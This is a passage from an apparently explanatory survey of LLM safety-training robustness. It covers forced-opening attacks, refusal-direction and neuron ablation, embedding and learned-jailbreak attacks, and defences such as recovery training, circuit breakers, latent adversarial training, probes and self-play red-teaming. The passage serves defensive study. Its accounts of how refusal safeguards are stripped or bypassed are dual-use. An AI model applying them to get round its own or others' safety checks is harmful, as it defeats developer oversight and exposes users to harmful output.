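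In a forced-opening attack, the attacker controls the start of the model's reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued unsafely 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time after 40.

### Why does the change stop so early?

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the training examples. People who write answers for supervised fine-tuning would not naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses reliably almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow one.

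*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces the problem to the training loss, which is a sum over tokens. It argues that the early terms in this sum have more influence on the weights. An early token depends on less text, so the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, passes back through fewer steps and weakens less. Early tokens also form part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive adjustments from many terms of the sum, while the last token contributes only its own.

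The evidence for this account is indirect. Bach and colleagues show that the KL divergence falls with token position, but they do not plot the size of the gradients. They also compare a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with a safety-trained Llama 3 model, so part of the divergence may come from the version change. Qi and colleagues measured gradients and found them largest at the early tokens, but they did so while fine-tuning a model on harmful answers, which undid its safety training.

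A simpler mechanism would fit the refusal-opening test. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the loss −log p pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. At the start of an answer to a harmful request, a pretrained model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, so the push is 0.95. After "I apologize, but I", it might already give "cannot" a probability of 0.98, so the push is only 0.02. Training on the later words of a refusal would then change the model little. If so, an example that places a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer should also produce a strong push there, because a pretrained model would give a refusal there a low probability.

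### Training on answers that begin badly

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. They collected 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the refusal came directly after the instruction. The other half, between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer came before the refusal, so the model had to learn to break off and refuse. The model also trained on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, which kept its other behaviour from changing.

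The divergence from the pretrained model rose at later positions, as intended, and the success rate of 40-token forced openings fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Success rates also fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for computer-optimised prompts and from 54.9% to 11.3% for attacks on the sampling settings. The model's win rate against an older assistant, a measure of general usefulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a further weakness in direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. DPO trains the model to widen the gap in probability between the refusal and the harmful answer, and its updates shrink as that gap grows. In the earlier example, the refusal becomes twice as likely and the harmful answer 1,000 times less likely. With β now at 0.5, the weight on the update falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. A refusal that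 started at a probability of 1% has therefore reached only 2% when training nearly stops. In their tests, DPO made safe tokens less likely after a harmful opening than they were in the original model.

Their method, DOOR, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2025, splits the task into two terms:

L = −log π(y_w | x, start of y_l) − (2/β) log σ(−β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

As before, y_w is the refusal and y_l the harmful answer. The first term is recovery training, and its push towards the refusal does not weaken as the gap widens. The second term is a form of unlearning that makes the harmful answer less likely than it was in the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to tokens that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them as the tokens to which a preference-trained model assigns much higher probability than the reference model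 does.

Alignment-Weighted DPO (Hu et al., ICLR 2026) also gives different parts of an answer different weights. It trains on answers that include a chain of thought about safety. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko write that it weights the reasoning and the final answer separately, based on how much correction each needs.

Bach and colleagues instead look for individual "base-favored" tokens, which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words, but penalising them during generation cut the success rate of short forced openings on a Llama 3.1 model from 47.5% to 0.2%. This is good evidence that the tokens matter. The training version lowers these tokens' scores in harmful contexts and pulls the model towards a target that exaggerates the difference between the safety-trained and pretrained models.

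*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the order of the training examples. An example counts as easy if the untrained model's answer resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages from easy to hard, and the pool of examples grows harder within each stage. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model, which resets the gap in the DPO loss to zero and restores the updates to full strength. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the full method lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 13.6 percentage points compared with standard DPO. A version without stages or resets lowered it by 9.7 points, so the gradual ordering seems to contribute more than the resets.

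Kumar and colleagues measured depth by computing how far training had lowered the log probability of each token in unsafe answers. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the reduction was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged curriculum. In natural logarithms, these correspond to lowering a typical token's probability by factors of about 27 and 8,000, respectively. The success rate across five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9% with the curriculum.

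The table gives success rates for forced-opening attacks. The tests use different prompts and opening lengths, so only rows for the same model are directly comparable.

| Remedy | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 54.7% | 21.0% |
| Recovery training | Llama-3-8B | 54.7% | 7.1% |
| DOOR | Llama-3-8B | 54.7% | 5.5% |
| W-DOOR | Llama-3-8B | 54.7% | 3.4% |
| Penalty on base-favored tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
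| Penalty on base-favored tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Staged curriculum instead of standard DPO | Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Most of the gain on Llama-3-8B comes from recovery training, and the additions in DOOR and W-DOOR contribute comparatively little. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues found that their penalty reduced the attack success rate from 23.0% to 0.5%, while recovery training reduced it to 0.8%.

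Some gaps come from the preference data rather than from token position. Kumar and colleagues checked two widely used preference datasets and found that the labels often did not show which answers were safe. In one, 82.2% of the "chosen" answers were unsafe, because annotators had only picked the less harmful of two. Coverage was also uneven. Harm categories that were rare in their cleaned training data made up 14% of training prompts but 39% of test prompts. After standard DPO, models answered 29.7% of the test prompts in these categories harmfully, compared with 16.5% in the well-covered ones. The staged curriculum reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%.

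### Refusal that depends on a few components

Refusal can also depend heavily on a single direction in the model's activations. This refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing it was enough to disable refusal in four models, even though other features also contribute to refusal. Six kinds of jailbreak all weakened this direction, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong call such refusal fail-open because the model complies when one part fails.

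Fail-closed training tries to give a model backup ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, the developer identifies the direction that refusal currently depends on, removes it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without them. A KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

In a Llama-3-8B model trained this way, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. When training blocked just the latest direction in each round, the same removal raised it to 97%. Those models had also learned several refusal directions, but the directions did not work independently. The mechanism is only partly clear, because the last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds produce some form of refusal that a search for directions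 cannot detect.

Across five models and six attacks, including three that tuned their prompts to each defended model, attacks on models with fail-closed training succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. The average for recovery training was 11.1%, largely because of Gemma-2-9B, where it lowered the rate only from 47.5% to 39.6%. On the other four models, it averaged 4.0%. A method that trains against perturbed activations averaged 2.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference from fail-closed training. Fail-closed training had a clearer advantage over that method on harmless requests, with its models answering 88.5% of them compared with 77.6%.

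Dashtbani and Dmitrienko apply a similar idea to neurons in *Addition by Subtraction*. They rank the neurons on which refusal most depends and switch them off in stages, starting with the most important, while DPO trains the rest of the network to refuse. They then switch all the neurons back on. On Llama-3-8B, an attack that deletes safety-related neurons scored 0.81 out of 1 before this training and 0.11 after it. The average success rate of ten kinds of prompt-based jailbreak fell from 48% to 18%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks.

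A control experiment on Gemma-2-2B supports the explanation. The neuron-deletion attack scored 0.71 on the original model, 0.52 after extra DPO alone, and 0.50 when training switched off random neurons. Switching off safety-related neurons during training lowered the score to 0.23. Deleting three times as many neurons in the attack raised it only to 0.27.

### Checking while the model writes

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, argue that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the answer. They tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B with harmful openings 500 tokens long, compared with 100 tokens in the recovery examples. The recovery-trained model refused 58.1% of the time on one benchmark, while the original model refused 0.4% of the time.

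Any-Depth Alignment is an alternative that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Chat software places a short marker before each of the assistant's turns, and refusal training has taught the model to judge requests at that marker. Any-Depth Alignment inserts the marker again at regular intervals while the model writes. One version has the model generate up to 20 tokens on a side branch after the marker and stops the answer if a refusal appears there. The other feeds the activations at the marker to a simple linear classifier, which determines whether to stop the answer.

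After the same 500-token openings, the side-branch version refused 90.8% of the time and the classifier version 100%. The classifier wrongly stopped only 0.4% of answers to harmless requests that sound harmful. A separate filter model from IBM caught 99.6% of the harmful answers, so the classifier's main advantage over a good filter is speed. Its check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while filter models took up to about half a second on a 10,000-token answer.

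The classifier also shows that a shallowly aligned model can represent the harm in its own answer without acting on it. Activations at the last generated token separated harmful from harmless answers poorly, but activations at the reinserted marker separated them more clearly as the answer grew longer. The check, like a filter on the server, protects only the copies that a provider runs, and a user may see some harmful text before the check takes effect.

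### Does deeper or more distributed refusal make a model safe?

How far into a response safety training reaches, measured by token position, predicts resistance to forced openings well, as expected, since both concern what a model does after a bad start. It is a weaker predictor of resistance to attacks spread over several turns. W-DOOR, the strongest method in Zhao and colleagues' forced-opening test on Llama-3-8B, lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks only from 52.1% to 44.7%. Representation rerouting, which trains on activations, lowered it to 21.3%, even though it still failed 33.8% of the forced-opening tests.

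Divergence also measures only how much a model has changed, so a high value doesn't show that the model has improved. A model that refused everything would diverge strongly from its pretrained version at every position. Kumar and colleagues' suppression measure avoids part of this problem because it tracks unsafe tokens, but the unsafe answers it uses came from the same dataset as the training examples.

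Training a model to refuse even after it has begun to answer does not guarantee that refusal is spread widely across its network. On Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR cut the success rate of forced-opening attacks from 34.6% to 0.5%, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's neuron-deletion attack still scored 0.62 on a W-DOOR version of the model, compared with 0.71 on the original.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether the training method determines how widely refusal is distributed. They trained three pretrained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary SFT, with SFT on safety reasoning, and with ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. The SFT data came from Hu and colleagues' work on Alignment-Weighted DPO. To locate refusal, they swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded the layers and components where a swap changed the outcome.

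Distributing refusal evenly over a model's components is not enough to make the model robust. In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary SFT and ORPO both distributed refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, but jailbreaks from one benchmark succeeded 44.2% of the time after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. However, the ORPO model refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. After training on safety reasoning, Gemma refused only 0.8% of these requests, but jailbreaks succeeded 38.6% of the time and refusal depended on a few components.

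Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods combined distributed refusal, safety that does not reduce general capability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. They tested only three methods, all on mid-sized models, and trained ORPO on different prompts because it needs paired answers. They did not test fail-closed training or Addition by Subtraction, both of which distributed refusal with little loss of capability. Even so, the conflict between distributed refusal and easy correction may be hard to avoid, because if a developer can fix a model's refusals by adjusting one component, an attacker with the weights can disable them in the same way.

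## Can training make a model resist attacks it has not seen?

Recovery examples protect a model against forced openings because researchers knew about that attack when they wrote them, but developers cannot write examples for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Adversarial training tries to address this by automatically searching for the model's failures during training and correcting them. Representation rerouting, better known as circuit breakers, disrupts the activations that accompany harmful text without searching for failures, so the protection might hold regardless of which prompt led to those activations.

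### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training nests a search inside each update. The inner search looks for the change to an input that makes the model behave worst, and the outer update adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely in spite of it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write this as a min–max problem. In simplified notation, the aim is to

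minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a harmful request and y for a safe answer. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give the safe answer. The set Δ contains the changes δ that the search may make, and E is an average over requests.

Suppose the search can choose from only three changes to a request. One version of the model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 under them, and another has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Training on the average loss would favour the first version, at 0.40 against 0.53. Adversarial training favours the second because its worst loss is lower, at 0.6 against 1.0. The second version is the better choice against an attacker, who needs only one change that works.

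The model learns to resist only the attacks the search can find, so its robustness depends heavily on Δ, the set of changes the search may make. The search can change the words of the prompt or directly change the activations inside the model.

### Searching over text: R2D2

The benchmark *HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that no model resisted all of them. Within a model family, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones, which suggests that training matters more than size. The paper also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which trains a model against an automated search over prompts.

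For each harmful request, the search looks for a prompt x that makes a chosen harmful opening t more likely. The outer update then minimises

L = −log(1 − π(t | x)) − log π(r | x) + L_SFT

where r is a fixed refusal and L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which protects utility. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful opening. It is 2.30 when that opening has a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The second term pulls the model towards the refusal.

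Searching for one attack prompt from scratch on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor (GPU). R2D2 makes 500 updates with eight attack prompts in each, so starting from scratch every time would take about 1,300 GPU hours for the search alone. Instead, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts. Before each update, it draws eight of them and improves each with five more search steps. It also replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep the prompts varied. The whole training run takes 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU hours.

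This kind of attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, then one of the most robust open models. R2D2 was also more robust than an otherwise similar model to every attack in the benchmark. But the gains were smaller against attacks that did not resemble the one used in training, and *HarmBench* concludes that a developer may need to train against several kinds of attack.

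### Searching over activations

Latent adversarial training leaves the prompt alone and perturbs the activations at several layers ("latent" here means internal). Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version, in which the search steers the model towards a particular harmful answer. They published it in July 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which used the method as a point of comparison, puts the objective in one line:

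min over θ, max over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ < 6

Within the model, f turns the prompt into activations and g turns those activations into an answer. The safe answer is y and the harmful one is ỹ. The inner search looks for a perturbation δ that makes the safe answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and the outer update does the reverse while δ is still in place. The limit on the length of δ stops the search from just scrambling the activations.

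Searching over activations takes less compute than searching over text because activations are continuous. A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each number, so the search can follow it directly, and 16 steps were enough in the setup above. Tokens can't be changed slightly, so a text search has to propose replacements and run the model on each to find out whether they help.

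Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained their model against perturbations of both the activations and the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of safety and usefulness, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The reduction in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold, because the number of passes does not reflect how many a GPU can run at once.

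Adding perturbations to ordinary refusal training made Llama-3-8B more resistant to attacks. The success rate, averaged over direct requests and five classes of attack, was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training alone, and 1.8% after refusal training with perturbations. None of the attack prompts had appeared in training, so a model can learn to resist attacks in text without seeing any. The true rates may be lower, because the automated grader sometimes counted harmless answers as successes. Training with perturbations also reduced the score on a test of general knowledge from 63.8% to 61.3%, a loss that refusal training alone did not cause.

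The method also helped with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model to switch on harmful behaviour. Earlier research had found that adversarial training on prompts could strengthen a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues removed backdoors without knowing the triggers, and did so more effectively by adding latent perturbations to DPO than by using DPO alone.

### Circuit breakers

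*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that searching for attacks is unnecessary because a developer can describe harmful answers much more easily than the endless prompts that might produce them. An attacker also has to keep the model producing harmful text throughout a long answer, so a defence can interrupt it at any step. The paper's method trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the ones that used to produce that text.

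The method changes the model's weights but not its architecture. It trains small add-on matrices that a developer can merge into the weights afterwards, so the finished model needs no more compute to run than the original.

The method needs two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safety training. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful.

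A model that already refuses harmful requests needs more carefully prepared training data, because such a request would only produce the activations of a refusal. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues kept the harmful answers in the circuit breaker set but removed the requests that came before them, and added refusals to the retain set. Leaving out those refusals lowered the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 0.6% but made the model less capable.

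A frozen copy of the original model serves as the reference. Let h₀ and h be the activations of the original and the new model on harmful text, and k₀ and k their activations on retained text. The loss is

L = c_s · ReLU(cos(h, h₀)) + c_r · ‖k − k₀‖

The cosine similarity cos(h, h₀) is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term, the rerouting loss, therefore pushes the new activations away from the old direction only until the two are perpendicular. The second term, the retain loss, is the distance between the new and old activations on text that should not be affected.

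The weights on the two terms change over the T steps of training:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

At the start of training, c_s is α and c_r is nearly zero, so training can move the harmful activations freely. By the end, both are α/2, so preserving ordinary behaviour is weighted as heavily as rerouting.

The table below shows the arithmetic with two-dimensional activations, although real ones have thousands of dimensions. The original model's activations are (3, 4) on a harmful text and (2, 1) on a harmless one. The settings α = 10 and T = 150 are those for Llama-3, and the other numbers are invented.

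| Step | Harmful text | Cosine | Harmless text | Distance | c_s and c_r | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4) | 1.0 | (2, 1) | 0 | 10 and 0 | 10.0 |
| 75 | (5, 0) | 0.6 | (2, 1.4) | 0.4 | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 150 | (−4, 3) | 0 | (2, 1.1) | 0.1 | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |

At step 75, for example, the cosine is (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5), or 0.6, and the loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.4. The harmless activations have drifted by 0.4 because the retain loss has had little weight so far. By step 150, they have nearly returned to their original values. Reversing the harmful activations to (−3, −4) would not reduce the loss any more than a cosine of 0 would, because the cosine would be −1 and ReLU would count it as zero.

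Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained each model for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They also tried pushing harmful activations towards random vectors, but this either failed to converge on Llama-3 or protected it less well. The loss does not specify what the model should say instead of a harmful answer. Under attack, a model with circuit breakers often begins a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text.

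### How well did rerouting work?

The table shows success rates for several classes of attack, along with the average over all ten test settings.

| Measure | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Computer-optimised prompts | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
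| Forced openings | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation score, out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

R2D2 did better than rerouting on computer-optimised prompts, the class it had trained against, and much worse on most of the others. This fits the argument that adversarial training prepares a model mainly for the attacks it was trained on. The comparison is imperfect because R2D2 started from the pretrained Mistral model and went through different fine-tuning, which may also explain part of its lower conversation score.

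Rerouting used no attack prompts in training, although Zou and colleagues chose its settings using attack prompts from *HarmBench*'s validation set. It kept both models' capability scores within about 1% of the originals, but the rerouted Llama-3 model refused about 31 of 500 harmless requests from real conversations, compared with about 11 for the original.

Rerouting also made models less likely to take harmful actions. Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 100 requests for such actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and forced it to begin its reply with the relevant command. The model complied 82% of the time before rerouting and 14% afterwards. Its score on a test of legitimate commands rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. In a model that reads images, rerouting reduced the success rate of attacks using manipulated images from 91.0% to 14.3%.

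These results support the claim that rerouting works against many kinds of prompt, but it generalises less well across kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was well protected against the category it was trained on, and its protection against the others depended on how close they were to its training data. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime alone. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of harm a model might produce, even though they can worry less about predicting attacks.

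### Reading activations without changing them

A developer could also watch for harmful activations without changing the weights, as one version of Any-Depth Alignment does. Zou and colleagues tested this with harmfulness probes, small classifiers trained to tell activations in the circuit breaker set from those in the retain set. A probe checks every token of the answer, and if it flags one, a refusal replaces the whole answer. To compare the probes fairly with the rerouted models, they adjusted the probes to stop about as many harmless conversations as those models refused.

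| Average attack success rate, five settings | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with a small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The better probe came within a few percentage points of rerouting, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from monitoring the whole answer for signs of harm. The test was easier for the probes, though, because the attackers did not know about them and did not try to evade them. Zou and colleagues expect that an informed attacker could evade them. Unlike rerouting, a probe is not part of the weights that people download, but a provider could use both.

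### Stronger attacks on the same models

Zou and colleagues tested attacks that manipulate the input embeddings directly, and reported success rates of 15.7% on the rerouted Mistral model and 9.6% on the rerouted Llama-3 model. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these rates suspiciously low and tried a stronger attack of the same class. It succeeded 57.2% of the time on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3, and 100% of the time on both when allowed up to 20 answers per request.

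Schwinn and Geisler consider this threat unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can only send ordinary input. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access the attack requires. The same attack succeeded every time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the weakness is not limited to circuit breakers. The attack's success against circuit breakers also indicates that rerouting leaves the harmful knowledge in the model and makes it harder to reach.

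Attacks in ordinary text were also a problem. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested circuit breakers against an attacker that learns, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The attacker began with ideas from ten published papers on jailbreaks, then trained on its own successful attempts against the rerouted Llama-3 model. On 100 harmful requests that it had not trained on, its success rate rose from 55% to 73%. The same attacker succeeded 57% of the time against a model it had never practised on, which had been given latent adversarial training.

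These rates are much higher than the 3.8% that Zou and colleagues reported, partly because Wang and colleagues gave the attacker eight tries at each request and counted a single success as enough. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 15% per try would produce 73% over eight. A rate of 15% is still about four times the earlier average, and the strength of the attacker explains at least some of that difference. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker, it succeeded only 8% of the time.

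### Training against an attacker in rounds

Wang and colleagues used the attacker to build a better defence. In each round, the attacker trains against a fixed defender. The defender then trains to refuse the attacks that succeeded, with harmless conversations mixed in to preserve its usefulness. The defender restarts from the original rerouted model each round, which reduces the risk of losing what it learned in earlier rounds.

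| Stage | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| Rerouted model, attacker before training | 55% |
| Rerouted model, attacker after training | 73% |
| Defender after round 1 | 4% |
| Same defender, attacker after more training | 9% |
| Defender after round 2 | 7% |

Most of the drop in the attacker's success rate came from the first round of training, and the second round reduced it by only two percentage points. After the first round, the attacker could regain only a little of its lost success, and the kind of prompt it had relied on most in round 1 fell from about a quarter of its successes to under 5%. Two rounds are too few to show whether the success rate would keep falling or stay at this level.

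Protection against attacks from outside this contest improved more slowly. One automated attack not used in training succeeded 100% of the time against the original rerouted model, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. It never succeeded against the model with latent adversarial training, so the two defences have different weaknesses.

The defender's average score on 11 capability tests stayed at about 56%, but some individual scores changed a lot. Its mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and its instruction-following score from 60.1% to 54.1%, while one programming score rose from 28.7% to 42.7%. The model with latent adversarial training averaged 47.2%. It scored 3.8% on another programming test, on which the rerouted model scored 57.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues had not found a loss that large in their tests of knowledge and conversation.

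### Covering more kinds of failure

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues offer an explanation for why some adversarially trained models can withstand an elaborate computer-optimised prompt yet answer a simple rewording of the same request. The min–max objective averages over all the requests that people might make, but a developer can only train on a limited sample. Most research has tried to improve the inner search around each example. If the examples cover too little of natural language, even a perfect search around each one will miss ordinary phrasings.

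Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a second language model to generate many natural prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer. It keeps the 16 most effective for each of 100 harmful behaviours and runs adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts, with perturbations of the input embeddings. They also prove a bound on the gap between the loss on generated prompts and the loss on all real ones. If the loss never exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from the real distribution by ε on average, then

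|R_real − R_generated| ≤ 2Mε

Here ε is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With M at 5 and ε at 0.1, the two losses can differ by at most 1. A more realistic generator should help because it lowers ε and so tightens the bound, but nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts, so a developer cannot calculate ε for an actual model.

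In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of latent adversarial training. The usual inner search aims at one fixed harmful answer, so the model trains repeatedly against the same sort of failure, while real jailbreaks lead to many sorts. Their search uses no target answer. It learns a set of perturbations at an early layer and measures the average shift cₖ that each one causes at a later layer, where the model's behaviour takes shape. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K].

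The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is higher when the shifts are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41, if they point in the same direction, and 2 if they are perpendicular. The search therefore scores higher when it finds new ways to make the model fail. The outer update trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of the perturbations and uses a KL penalty to preserve its answers to harmless requests.

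The table below shows results averaged over seven attacks. Chen and colleagues use StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more harmful answers.

| Model and measure | Original | Targeted latent training | Distributional training | Target-free latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmfulness | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
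| Mistral-7B, harmfulness | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, harmless requests refused | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Much of the new method's lead comes from one code-based attack. On Llama-3-8B, that attack scored 22.3 against the original model, 19.2 after targeted latent training and 8.3 after the new target-free version. The older methods had hardly affected it, as one would expect if they trained the model against too narrow a range of failures. The new method also doubled the model's refusals of harmless but sensitive requests.

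To test whether variety was responsible, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different sets of perturbations. The 64 most dissimilar ones protected the model as well as all 512, and both sets did better than a single targeted perturbation. This suggests that extra perturbations add little once the set is varied. However, the test did not include a set of 64 similar perturbations, so it does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of number.

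### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Self-play trains the attacker and defender at the same time, whereas training in rounds keeps one fixed while the other improves. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a single model for both roles. A separate judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for a complete failure. The game is zero-sum, so the two rewards cannot rise together while neither side improves.

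OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model alongside a varied group of defenders, with about as much computing power as the company used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. They focused on prompt injection. The attacker earns a reward when a planted instruction works, and the defender earns one when it ignores the instruction and completes the user's task, so a defender gains nothing by refusing everything.

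In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced several, it learned to search for weaknesses specific to each model, and attacks that worked on one often failed on another. Self-play produced more robust defenders than training against a fixed attacker did.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the finished attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 but kept the attacker private.

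Wallace and colleagues tested how far the protection extended beyond the training data. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area of use and left coding agents out of the training. The share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on every held-out test, with a high of 89%. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked the finished model in unfamiliar scenarios and succeeded less than 4% of the time.

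GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a public collection of human-written attacks, though those attacks had targeted earlier models. The 4% figure comes from an attacker that adapts to the model it is attacking, but GPT-5.6 had trained against that same attacker's methods. An independently trained attacker of similar strength would be a better test of resistance to unseen attacks.

OpenAI says it checked for excessive refusals and reports that the training did not reduce normal capabilities. The evidence is much stronger for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. GPT-Red had less training on requests for prohibited content, attacks spread over several turns and images. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

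## What do changes to the architecture add?

Adversarial training changes a model's weights but not the computation that uses them. An architectural change alters that computation, for example by changing how the model represents text, what happens to a token after the model produces it, or which parts of the network are used. A rough test is whether the new model's weights would run in the old model's program. They would after refusal training or circuit-breaker training, but most of the designs below need some change to the program, though often a small one. All of them also rely on training to make use of the change.

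### One stream of tokens

A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. The token "delete" gets the same vector whether a user typed it as an order or it appeared in a web page the user wanted summarised, so the model has to infer which it is from the surrounding text. Applications usually help by putting reserved marker tokens around each part of the input, but the model has to interpret those markers too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the markers as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

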